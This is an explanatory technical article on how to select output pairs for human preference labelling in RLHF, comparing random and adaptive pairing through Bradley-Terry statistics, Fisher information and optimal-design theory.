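# Random and adaptive pair selection for collecting human preference data on a fixed budget

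## How preference labels are collected and what random pairing means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly language models, on people's judgements of the models' outputs. An annotator reads two outputs and chooses the better one, and each such choice is called a preference label. The method suits qualities that nobody can put into a formula, such as tone or helpfulness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

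Preference labels cost money, so every project has an annotation budget, the number of labels it can buy. Collectors commonly spend it on pairs drawn at random. The alternative is adaptive pairing, choosing the next pairs based on the labels collected so far. Published estimates of how many labels and how much annotator time this saves differ widely.

### One label, from prompt to policy

Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments of outputs from many language models. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, outputs only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers GPT-4's output.

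Developers usually collect and use preference labels in a three-step process, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. For InstructGPT, people first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers tuned a pretrained language model to imitate them. This produced a first policy, the term for the model under training when it is considered as a source of outputs.

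In the second step, the policy generates several outputs for each of a new set of prompts, annotators compare them, and the developers fit a reward model to their comparisons. A reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer with a layer that produces one number. Fitting the reward model to the South African label raises the reward of the Ramaphosa answer relative to the Zuma answer. Because the same network computes every reward, it also shifts the rewards of many other outputs.

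Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy so that its outputs earn higher rewards. The objective includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the policy could otherwise drift towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. This last step uses no annotators. Developers can repeat the second and third steps with fresh comparisons from the improved policy, although Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the policies of the first step.

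Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one output as well as which one they prefer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five- and eight-point scales that run from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other. The most common practice is to discard the strength before training and keep only which output was preferred.

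### The Bradley-Terry model and how developers fit it

Turning choices into numbers takes a rule that links the two. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which is mathematically the same thing as the Elo system for rating chess players. It gives the chance that output A beats output B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

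where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two rewards. Their difference is the reward gap. A few values give a feel for the scale:

| Reward gap | Chance that A wins | Labels out of 100 that go to B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 73% | 27 |
| 2 | 88% | 12 |
| 4 | 98% | 2 |

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so preference labels cannot determine an output's absolute reward. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all rewards so that the human-written answers averaged zero.

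Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the rewards until the model gives the highest possible probability to the full set of annotators' choices. That probability is the product of the chances the model gives to each chosen answer. If A beat B in seven labels out of ten, the best fit gives A a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. If A won all ten, the product keeps growing as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. This is a problem for developers who have only one label per pair.

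Training adjusts a reward model in small steps, each of which pushes the score gap in favour of the chosen output. The size of the push is one minus the chance the model had already given that output of being chosen. If the model scores one output 4 points above the other, the push is 0.02 when the labeler chooses that output and 0.98 when the labeler chooses the other.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, shortens the path by leaving out the reward model. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra. For any given reward, the penalised objective of the third step has a known best policy, and one can turn that relation round and express the reward through the policy:

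$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is infeasible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same prompt. The developers put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on the labels as they would train any classifier. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that both routes use the same labels.

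### Scoring a fixed list and training a reward model

The Bradley-Terry model is used in two rather different ways, and the difference matters for any claim about savings. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) distinguish them clearly in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*.

One use of preference labels is to score a fixed list of items. An example is the chatbot arena, a public site where people compare the answers of competing language models. It had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. Each model has one unknown score, and nobody needs a prediction for a model outside the list. In theory, estimating $N$ scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ random comparisons. For 130 models that is roughly 630, ignoring constants, which is far fewer than the arena collected.

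The other use of preference labels is to train a reward model. Here the "players" are individual outputs, and collectors typically compare each one once, which gives $N/2$ labels for $N$ outputs. That is below the theoretical minimum for scoring each output separately, and separate scores wouldn't help anyway, because the policy will go on to produce outputs that nobody has compared. Reward models instead compute the reward from features of the text. In the simplest version, given by Liu and colleagues, a language model turns the prompt and output into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B), and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. The fit then has 4,096 unknown weights however many outputs the collector compares, and every label helps estimate all of them.

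When ranking a fixed list, an adaptive scheme can compare two items again if their order is still in doubt, or compare each with a third. When collecting data for a reward model, it mostly chooses which new text to have labelled, and those labels have to improve the model's predictions on other text. A reduction in the number of labels needed to rank a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would also need fewer.

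### How collectors form pairs

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) formally describes the simplest method, in which each query consists of two outputs drawn at random from a finite set of outputs to one question. Strictly, random pair sampling means drawing uniformly from the available pairs, regardless of the answers to earlier queries. A common version draws one such pair per prompt.

The result of random pairing depends on the candidate pool, meaning the prompts and outputs from which pairs can be drawn. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, the pairs came from a single policy, and many were close, with no unambiguous right answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which the two outputs for each prompt came from two different models, out of a group of 17 with 2 billion to 340 billion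 parameters. On general, scientific and coding prompts, the labels clustered at "better" for one output or the other. On multilingual prompts they clustered near a tie, possibly because a different vendor supplied the annotators or because the prompts were easier. Random draws from these pools would give quite different mixtures of reward gaps, so an adaptive scheme that beats random pairing on one pool might have little to gain on another.

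Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt, then trained on every pair the ranking implied (6 pairs from four outputs, 36 from nine). With about 33,000 training prompts, this gives between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. These pairs are less informative than the same number of separate labels, because eight comparisons between neighbours are enough to fix a ranking of nine, and an annotator who misreads one output can spoil eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from each prompt together, which also saved computation. Label counts from different papers may not be comparable, because a ranking of nine can be counted as one label or as 36.

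Two recent technical reports describe preference labels that don't come from people. A model or formula that supplies labels in place of a person is called a simulated annotator. For the Japanese model in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers drew prompts mostly at random and sampled four outputs for each. A judge model scored all four, and the developers paired the highest-scoring output with the lowest. They dropped pairs in which one output was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn to prefer a certain length. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two kinds of pair. In the first, a model with 32 billion parameters writes the preferred output and a model with 0.6 billion writes the rejected one, and the developers assume this order is right without having the outputs judged. In the second, a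 GPT model judges a set of outputs that always includes some from weak models, and the worst of the set becomes the rejected output.

An older method, which Lambert attributes to the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

In all of these judged recipes, the developers choose the pair after the judge has scored the outputs, so the selection determines what they train on but saves no judgements. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for example, pay for four scores per prompt and discard the middle two. This is sensible when a judgement costs a fraction of a cent, but a collector who pays people has to choose the pair before anyone has read it.

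### What a collector can choose

A collector chooses the prompts, outputs, pairs, repeats and number of rounds. In each round, the collector chooses a batch of pairs, has people label them and updates the estimates.

Wang and colleagues chose their prompts by stratified sampling, over languages for some subsets and over topic and complexity for others, to get broad coverage. The outputs depend on which models write them and how many the collector asks for. Pairs usually share a prompt, but need not: *Reviving The Classics* (2025) and Sun and colleagues both point out that a reward model built on text features can learn from outputs to different prompts. (DPO in the form above cannot, since $Z(x)$ would no longer cancel.)

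Improving on random pairing requires a selection rule, a formula that scores candidate pairs to determine which ones annotators label. In designed selection, the rule can run before any label exists. A typical rule uses Fisher information, a measure of how much one label is expected to narrow an estimate. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests such a method separately on choosing prompts and choosing pairs of outputs. In the first task, each of 1,000 prompts comes with two outputs, and the method picks 175 prompts to label. In the second, each prompt comes with eight outputs, and the method picks one of the 28 possible pairs.

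In adaptive pairing, the rule for choosing pairs can use the answers collected so far. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) is a recent example that uses a language model to simulate the annotator, and the 2017 paper that founded modern RLHF used a version of the idea. Adaptive pairing needs at least two rounds of labeling, and buyers of human labels don't get many. According to Lambert, a typical contract delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, so earlier answers can guide the choice of later pairs about five times.

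Collecting several labels for one pair uses budget that could go to new pairs. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair and kept the three answers that agreed best, so their 40,476 pairs required more than 120,000 labels. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), at least three annotators voted on each pair of long research reports, and the suggested time was 10 to 15 minutes per person. At that pace, each pair took at least half an hour of annotator time, enough to label three different pairs once each.

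### Model uncertainty and label noise

Whether a repeat label is worth paying for depends on the kind of uncertainty the collector faces. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is the kind that more labels would remove. For example, if a reward model was trained only on English prompts, its ranking of two Korean answers may be close to a guess, even if every Korean speaker would pick the same answer. A modest number of Korean labels would fix this.

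Label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, is disagreement or inconsistency that more labels would not remove. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. An annotator who answers afresh each time would be expected to repeat their choices at that rate on pairs where one output has an 80% chance of winning, or a reward gap of about 1.4. With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

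People also disagree with one another, and the annotators of Ouyang and colleagues agreed 72.6% of the time. In the standard reading of the Bradley-Terry model, as Sun and colleagues reconstruct it, each annotator has a fixed answer to each pair, and the only randomness is in who gets asked. The repeat test does not fit that reading, since the same people changed their answers in about a third of cases. Sun and colleagues show that the model's formula also follows if chance affects each judgment. In that case, asking one person twice gives different information from asking two people once.

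A reward model that predicts 50% for a pair may not have learned which answer people prefer, as with the Korean answers, or its prediction may be correct because people are evenly split. A rule that selects only pairs with predictions near 50% will send both kinds to annotators, who will keep disagreeing on the second kind however many labels the collector buys.

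## How much one comparison can tell: the mathematics of scoring a fixed list

If annotators' answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, a label carries the most information when each item in the pair has a 50% chance of being preferred. This is why some selection rules favour pairs with predictions near 50%. The gain from this depends on how far apart the items' scores are and on what the collector wants to know about them.

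### The information in one label

Take two outputs with reward gap $g$, so that A wins with chance $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Write the label as $y = 1$ if the annotator chooses A and $y = 0$ otherwise. The model gives that label a log-probability of $y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)$, and the slope of this expression in $g$ is $y - p$. A steep slope means that the label pulls hard on the estimate of the gap. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope over the two possible answers:

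$$I(g) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 0.25. With $k$ labels on the pair, the variance of the estimated gap is about $1/(k\,I)$, so a pair with half the information needs twice as many labels for the same accuracy.

| Reward gap | Information per label | Share of the peak | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 100% | 16 |
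| 0.5 | 0.235 | 94% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 79% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 42% | 38 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 7% | 226 |

At a gap of 4, the collector has paid for an answer that was nearly certain. But the curve is fairly flat near the top, and a pair with a gap of 1 still gives 79% of the maximum information. A selection rule therefore gets most of the benefit by avoiding very lopsided pairs, and loses little if it misses the perfectly even one.

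Suppose a collector has four outputs with rewards 0, 0.5, 2 and 4. The six possible pairs have gaps of 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2, 3.5 and 4, and their information values are 0.235, 0.149, 0.105, 0.105, 0.028 and 0.018. The average is 0.107, so a label on a random pair gives, on average, 43% of the maximum information. A collector who always picks the closest pair, the outputs at 0 and 0.5, gets 94% of the maximum from each label but learns nothing about the other two outputs.

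### Why the closest pairs are not always the best

Statisticians draw a comparison graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that annotators have compared. The graph has to be connected. If it splits into two parts, no label compares an item in one part with an item in the other, so the difference in reward between the parts cannot be determined from the labels.

A connected graph can still give imprecise estimates. With five items whose rewards are one unit apart and a budget of 40 labels, the collector could compare only neighbours, with ten labels for each of the four pairs, or compare all ten pairs, with four labels each. The variance of the estimated gap between two items equals the resistance between them in an electrical circuit where each compared pair is a wire. The wire's resistance is one divided by the product of the number of labels and the information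 per label. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) proved more generally, in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, that with many labels per pair, the relative error of the estimates grows with the square root of the graph's resistance.

| Spread of the 40 labels | Variance, middle item against its neighbour | Variance, one end against the other | Average over all ten pairs |
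|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbouring pairs, 10 labels each | 0.51 | 2.03 | 1.02 |
| All ten pairs, 4 labels each | 0.68 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| Seven pairs one or two units apart, 5.7 labels each | 0.51 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Comparing only neighbours estimates a neighbouring gap better than spreading the labels evenly over all ten pairs, but it estimates the distance between the ends much worse. With only neighbours compared, that distance is the sum of four estimated gaps, and their errors add up. Spreading the labels provides many other routes between the ends, although each wide pair carries little information. The compromise in the last row drops only the three widest pairs. It matches the neighbours-only plan on the neighbouring gap, nearly matches the even spread between the ends, and has the lowest average. Its advantage over the even spread is a modest 11%.

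The ranking of these plans also depends on how the collector measures success. D-optimality, a standard criterion in the design of experiments, minimises the volume of plausible values for all the rewards taken jointly, which means maximising the determinant of the information matrix. The neighbours-only plan is best by this criterion, with a determinant of 14.9 against 12.2 for the compromise and 5.4 for all ten pairs. This agrees with *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019), which proves that among designs with the fewest possible distinct pairs (one fewer than the number of items), every D-optimal one is a chain. For a chain, or any other graph without loops, the determinant is the product of the information on its links. That product is larger when linked items have closer rewards, and it doesn't depend on the length of the route between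 the ends. Exact answers are hard to find for designs with more pairs. Even for three items with all three pairs compared, they were unknown until *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians* (2022) worked them out.

A collector can chain true neighbours only after learning the order. If the same five items are chained blindly, as first, fourth, second, fifth, third, each link spans two or three units and the variance between the two ends of the chain rises to 6.3. Random pairing avoids this failure without any prior knowledge of the order.

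### A ceiling on what closeness can gain

No label carries more than 0.25, and a label on a random pair carries the average of $p(1-p)$ over all pairs. Write that average as $\bar I$. However cleverly a collector picks close pairs, the total information in a budget can exceed that of random pairing by at most a factor of

$$\frac{0.25}{\bar I}$$

A collector can estimate this ratio without fitting any rewards. Two annotators who answer independently agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$, so the average agreement rate over random pairs is $1 - 2\bar I$. The table gives the ceiling for lists with normally distributed rewards.

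| Standard deviation of the rewards | Average information, random pair | Agreement between two annotators | Ceiling | Largest saving in labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 55% | 1.1 | 10% |
| 1.15 | 0.170 | 66% | 1.5 | 32% |
| 2 | 0.120 | 76% | 2.1 | 52% |

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators corresponds to $\bar I = 0.137$ and a ceiling of about 1.8. For pairs like theirs, favoring close pairs could therefore save at most 45% of the labels. When agreement is near 55%, almost every pair is already close, so doing so would save almost none.

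The ceiling assumes a well-fitted estimator and plenty of labels. Fisher information predicts an estimate's variance only when the estimate is near the truth, and with a handful of labels the estimate may not be finite. The ceiling also measures total information, regardless of which scores it helps estimate. A scheme can beat the ceiling by gathering more information about the scores the collector needs, or by fitting the labels better than its rival does. If an experiment reports a fivefold saving on a list with a ceiling of 1.5, choosing close pairs can't explain the whole saving.

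Most collectors won't get near the ceiling either. For the five items above, the ceiling is 2.07, because a random pair averages 0.121, but the best of the three plans lowered the average variance by a factor of only 1.13 compared with evenly spread labels. No pair on that list is perfectly even, and a scheme that used only the closest pairs would again link the items in a chain.

### When evenly spread pairs are nearly optimal

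Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how the choice of graph affects the estimation of all the rewards together. They assume that the graph is connected, that the collector fixes the pairs before seeing any label, and that every reward lies within $B$ of zero, so no gap exceeds $2B$. They measure the squared error summed over the items, for the worst-case set of rewards within that bound.

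With $N$ items and $n$ labels, this error is at least of order $N^2/n$ for any graph. Comparing all pairs equally often achieves that rate. So does a star, in which every item is compared with one fixed reference item, and so does an expander, in which each item is compared with only a few others but every group of items is well linked to the rest. Random pairs also achieve it once there are well over $N \log N$ of them. A chain, a ring, and two tightly knit groups joined by a single pair all do worse, with an error of at least order $N^3/n$.

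Shah and colleagues tested the prediction with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three experiments, they randomly assigned 140 workers to one of five graphs. The workers compared quantities with known values: the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. The researchers then estimated the values from five workers' answers at a time. Comparing all pairs gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest. The experiments tested factual judgments rather than preferences, and none of the five schemes was adaptive.

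Random pairing is therefore close to optimal only in a loose sense, because the theorem ignores constant factors. When all rewards are equal, for example, a star gives twice the variance of comparing all pairs, yet both count as optimal. The constants also depend on the bound $B$. One of them, 0.25 divided by the information at the widest permitted gap, is 2.4 for $B = 1$ and 14 for $B = 2$. A saving of a third or a half would therefore be consistent with the theorem. But with bounded gaps, the theorem does rule out a saving that keeps growing with the length of the list from choosing pairs better in advance.

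*Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that the chain's poor result assumes the worst possible arrangement of items on the graph. A collector who already knows the items' approximate scores can arrange them better.

### Long lists and sorting

The ceiling depends heavily on the bound on the gaps. Suppose that neighbouring items are always one unit apart, so the range of rewards grows with the list. With 100 items, the rewards span 99 units, and the outcome of nearly every random pair is almost certain in advance. The average information falls to 0.0074 and the ceiling rises to about 34. With 200 items, the ceiling is about 67.

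Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, studied lists of this kind, with random spacings that have the same average everywhere on the list. Earlier results, as they summarise them, indicate that a collector who picks all the pairs in advance needs on the order of $N^2$ labels to recover the ranking, and that picking them at random is essentially as good as any other advance choice. Their adaptive alternative is Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm that picks one item at random, compares every other item with it, splits the list into winners and losers, and repeats the procedure within each part. Because Quicksort compares items only with others on the same side of every earlier split, the gaps between compared items shrink as the sorting proceeds, and the algorithm finds close pairs without estimating any rewards.

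One pass takes on the order of $N \log N$ labels, even when some answers are wrong. Maystre and Grossglauser proved that, with such errors in the answers, the total error in rank across all items grows only in proportion to $N$, and no item lands more than on the order of $\log N$ places from its true rank. No method that compares each pair at most once can reduce that total error by more than a constant factor.

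Their second theorem is about getting nearly every rank exactly right. The method combines many passes and needs on the order of $N \log^6 N$ labels, against $N^2$ for random pairs. Ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, $N \log^6 N$ is smaller than $N^2$ only for lists of more than about 24 million items, so the single-pass guarantee is the relevant one for lists of practical size.

### When items share a known structure

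*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) reports a much larger saving under much stronger assumptions. Each item has a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions. The annotator's taste is an unknown point in the same space, and the annotator always prefers the item nearer to that point. In the basic version, the answers contain no errors.

This geometry rules out most rankings. For each comparison, the points equally far from both items divide the space in two, and the label shows which side the annotator's point is on. Without the geometric structure, 100 items have $100!$ possible orders, and identifying one takes at least 525 yes-or-no answers. In two dimensions, only about 12 million orders are possible, and 24 answers could in principle be enough.

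The algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those before it. If the earlier labels already imply the result of a comparison, it fills that result in. Otherwise it asks the annotator. After $k$ items, the region where the annotator's point could still lie is so small that the chance of a given comparison needing a label falls roughly as $1/k^2$. The expected number of labels is therefore proportional to $d \log N$. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak found that the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of labels.

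Random pairs do badly here because an exact ranking depends on the few boundaries that enclose the annotator's point, so at least $d$ particular pairs must be labelled. If a collector labels half of all pairs at random, the chance of including all of them is at most about 25% in two dimensions and 0.1% in ten. The collector would have to label almost every pair to be reasonably sure of the exact ranking.

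It is less clear how much of this holds with real annotators. If errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate $q$, the algorithm can repeat each question and take a majority vote, with the number of repeats growing with $1/(1-2q)^2$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the error rate rises as the gap between two items' scores shrinks. The factor $1/(1-2q)^2$ is about 4.7 for a gap of 1 and about 400 for a gap of 0.1. Earlier labels are also least likely to settle the order of close pairs. *PARWiS* (2026), on picking a winner with very few comparisons, likewise describes the method as struggling with Bradley-Terry noise.

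Jamieson and Nowak also tested a version for annotators who repeat the same mistake whenever they see the same pair. It decides a doubtful pair by a vote over comparisons with third items. On human judgements of the similarity of 100 audio signals, this version used a two-dimensional map of the signals and 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and got 31% of the pairs wrong. The map alone, with no limit on comparisons, got 23% wrong. But they had built the map from the full set of human similarity judgements, so the 14.5% doesn't include the judgements needed to build it.

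For text, a language model can supply positions without any labelling, but in far too many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, every order of up to $d + 1$ items is possible, so the positions rule out none. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so this applies to any list of up to 4,097 outputs. The saving would require people's preferences to vary along only a few known directions.

### Ranking without the Bradley-Terry model

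In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) dropped both the geometry and the Bradley-Terry formula. They defined an item's win rate as its chance of beating another item picked at random from the list. The task is to sort the items by win rate into groups of chosen sizes, such as the top ten and the rest, with a small permitted chance of error. Groups of one item each give a complete ranking.

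In every round, their algorithm compares each undecided item with a random opponent and updates the item's win rate and margin of error. Once the win rate is clearly above or below a group boundary, the algorithm assigns the item to a group and stops collecting labels for it. It adapts by deciding which items still need labels. It doesn't favour close pairs, so the limit on the gain from choosing close pairs doesn't apply.

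To find the top $k$ items, random pairing needs on the order of $N \log N / \Delta^2$ labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in win rate between the last item in and the first item out. The adaptive algorithm needs on the order of

$$\sum_{i \le k} \frac{1}{(\tau_i - \tau_{k+1})^2} + \sum_{i > k} \frac{1}{(\tau_k - \tau_i)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\tau_i$ is the win rate of the item ranked $i$. Random pairing in effect gives every item the number of labels that the hardest decision requires. The adaptive algorithm pays each item's own price. For the top 10 of 100 items with equally spaced win rates, the sum is about 3.2 divided by the squared spacing, against 100 for random pairing, a ratio of about 31 before constants and logarithms. If instead the top ten are all tied with one another and the other ninety are all tied too, every item is equally hard to place and the advantage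 disappears.

Heckel and colleagues proved that knowing the Bradley-Terry model holds saves at most a logarithmic factor in comparisons if no pair's outcome is close to certain. When answers are nearly certain, a sorting method can find the best item with on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, while their algorithm needs $N^2 \log N$. Their simulations with ten items were consistent with both results, since the algorithm outperformed two methods built for Bradley-Terry data except when the most lopsided pairs approached certainty. When they replaced some of the win probabilities with random numbers, the failure rates of those two methods became very large, while their own algorithm stayed reliable.

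The guarantee relies on very wide margins of error. With 100 items and a 10% permitted chance of error, the published formula still requires a difference in win rate of about 0.47 after 1,000 comparisons per item. Heckel and colleagues call their constants conservative and used narrower margins in their simulations. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports a small practical test on two datasets. With between 8 and 256 comparisons, the adaptive algorithm estimated the items' win rates almost exactly as well as plain counting, and many pairs remained unresolved. This roughly fits the theory, since the test scored the accuracy of every win rate, which is the goal that adaptivity helps least.

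### Why the best item or an exact order gains more

When the goal is to estimate every reward, each item needs about the same precision. Moving labels from one item to another makes the first item's estimate worse and changes the total error little. But the number of labels needed to put two items in the right order depends steeply on the gap $g$ between their rewards. It is roughly proportional to $1/(I\,g^2)$, where $I$ is the Fisher information from one label. Being 95% sure of the order takes about 14 labels for two items one unit apart, and about 1,080 for two items 0.1 apart.

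Consider ten items with neighbours one unit apart, except for a middle pair only 0.1 apart. Suppose the collector wants to be 95% sure of the order of each neighbouring pair. Spreading labels evenly over all 45 pairs takes about 20,000 labels, even counting the indirect evidence about the close pair from comparisons with other items. If the collector already knows which pair is close, about 1,080 labels on that pair and 14 on each of the other eight neighbouring pairs are enough, or about 1,200 in all. An adaptive scheme needs some extra labels at the start to find the close pair, but would still need less than a tenth as many labels as even spreading. The concentrated plan would be very poor for estimating all ten rewards equally well, because nine-tenths of its labels go to one pair.

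Finding the best item is similar. An item that keeps losing can be dropped early, because it doesn't matter whether it ranks 60th or 70th. In *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) present what they believe is the first algorithm for finding the top $k$ items that provably matches the theoretical minimum number of comparisons under a family of models in which each item has a hidden utility. The match holds in the limit as the permitted chance of error goes to zero, which requires very large budgets.

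The largest theoretical savings thus come with goals that require fine distinctions. Whether those distinctions matter depends on the use. A public ranking of chatbots has to put one model first, so even a tiny gap at the top is worth resolving. For a collector who wants to know which outputs people like, two outputs 0.1 apart are almost interchangeable, since people would choose the better one only 52.5% of the time. Most of the 20,000 labels in the example go to answering a question that this collector could leave open.

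## What theory says about training a reward model or policy

Training a reward model means estimating feature weights shared across outputs instead of a separate score for each output. The simplest version is $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of features for prompt $x$ and output $y$, and $\theta$ is the list of unknown weights. The reward gap between outputs A and B is $\theta^\top z$, where $z = \phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$ is the difference between their features. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting the Bradley-Terry model is then a logistic regression on feature differences.

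### The information matrix

A label still carries $p(1-p)$ of Fisher information about the gap of the pair it belongs to. Multiplying this by $zz^\top$, a square table with a row and a column for each feature, converts it into information about the weights. The sum over all labelled pairs is the information matrix:

$$M = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

With enough labels, the variance of the predicted gap for any pair with feature difference $z$ is about $z^\top M^{-1} z$, even if nobody has labelled that pair. Scoring a fixed list of outputs is the special case in which each output has its own feature.

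The matrix changes which pairs are worth labelling. Two nearly identical outputs each have about a 50% chance of being chosen, so $p(1-p)$ is near its peak, but $z$ is close to zero and the label provides almost no information about the weights. With a single feature of weight 1, the gap equals the feature difference $g$, and the information about the weight is $g^2p(1-p)$. This is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.42 at a gap of 2. It peaks at 0.44 for a gap of 2.4, where annotators choose the same output 92% of the time, and falls to 0.28 at a gap of 4.

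When outputs vary on several features, a collector can sometimes find two that are evenly matched but very different. If one output is much more thorough and the other much more polite, the two advantages may cancel out. The label then carries full information about how people trade thoroughness against politeness.

### What the designs optimise

Different ways of measuring the size of a matrix give different design criteria. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $M$, as it does for a fixed list, but here the aim is to reduce the joint uncertainty about the weights. An A-optimal design minimises the trace of $M^{-1}$, which is the sum of the variances of the estimated weights. Unlike the D-optimal choice, the A-optimal choice depends on the units of the features, which matters because a language model's features have no natural units. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance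 of any predicted gap in the candidate pool.

All three depend on $p$, which depends on the unknown weights. A collector without labels can guess the weights, or drop the factor $p(1-p)$ and use the plain sum of $zz^\top$. Without the factor, a classical theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same.

### Why coverage can gain more than closeness

Suppose 99% of prompts involve one feature, the other 1% involve another, and the two outputs for each prompt are almost evenly matched. Every label then carries the full 0.25, so the ceiling on the gain from close pairs is 1, and choosing closer pairs doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. But 100 random prompts miss the rare feature with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, while a designed selection can include it as often as the collector likes.

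| Split of 100 labels, common : rare | Variance of the gap, common prompt | Variance of the gap, rare prompt | Average over prompts in their natural mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 : 1 (typical random draw) | 0.040 | 4.0 | 0.080 |
| 50 : 50 (D-, A- and G-optimal) | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 91 : 9 (best for the average) | 0.044 | 0.44 | 0.048 |

The even split saves many labels only for rare prompts. Random sampling would need about 5,000 labels to estimate the rare gap as well as the even split does with 100. For the average prompt, the even split is no better than random sampling, and the best possible split saves only 40% of the labels. The two tie in the last column because, if every label is equally informative, a G-optimal design with $n$ labels and $d$ features has a variance of $4d/n$ on its worst pair, and random sampling has the same variance on average over the pool.

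### A set of prompts on which random sampling fails

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) prove that, for some sets of prompts, a collector who draws prompts uniformly at random will very probably end up with a policy that is badly wrong on at least one prompt, even if the collector can choose the two outputs freely.

The example has $N$ prompts, two outputs per prompt and two features. The feature difference is $(1, 0)$ for $N-1$ of the prompts and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ for the remaining one. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so output A is better by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. Setting $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$ makes annotators choose A with probability $1 - 1/N$.

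If the budget $T$ is much smaller than $N$, the random draws probably miss the odd prompt and every label probably favours A. The best-fitting weight vector of length at most $\alpha$ then puts all its weight on the first feature. It gives correct predictions on the common prompts but wrongly predicts that B is better on the odd prompt. The chance of this failure is at least $1 - 2T/N$. With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, the policy therefore has at least a 98% chance of losing 9.2 units of reward on the odd prompt.

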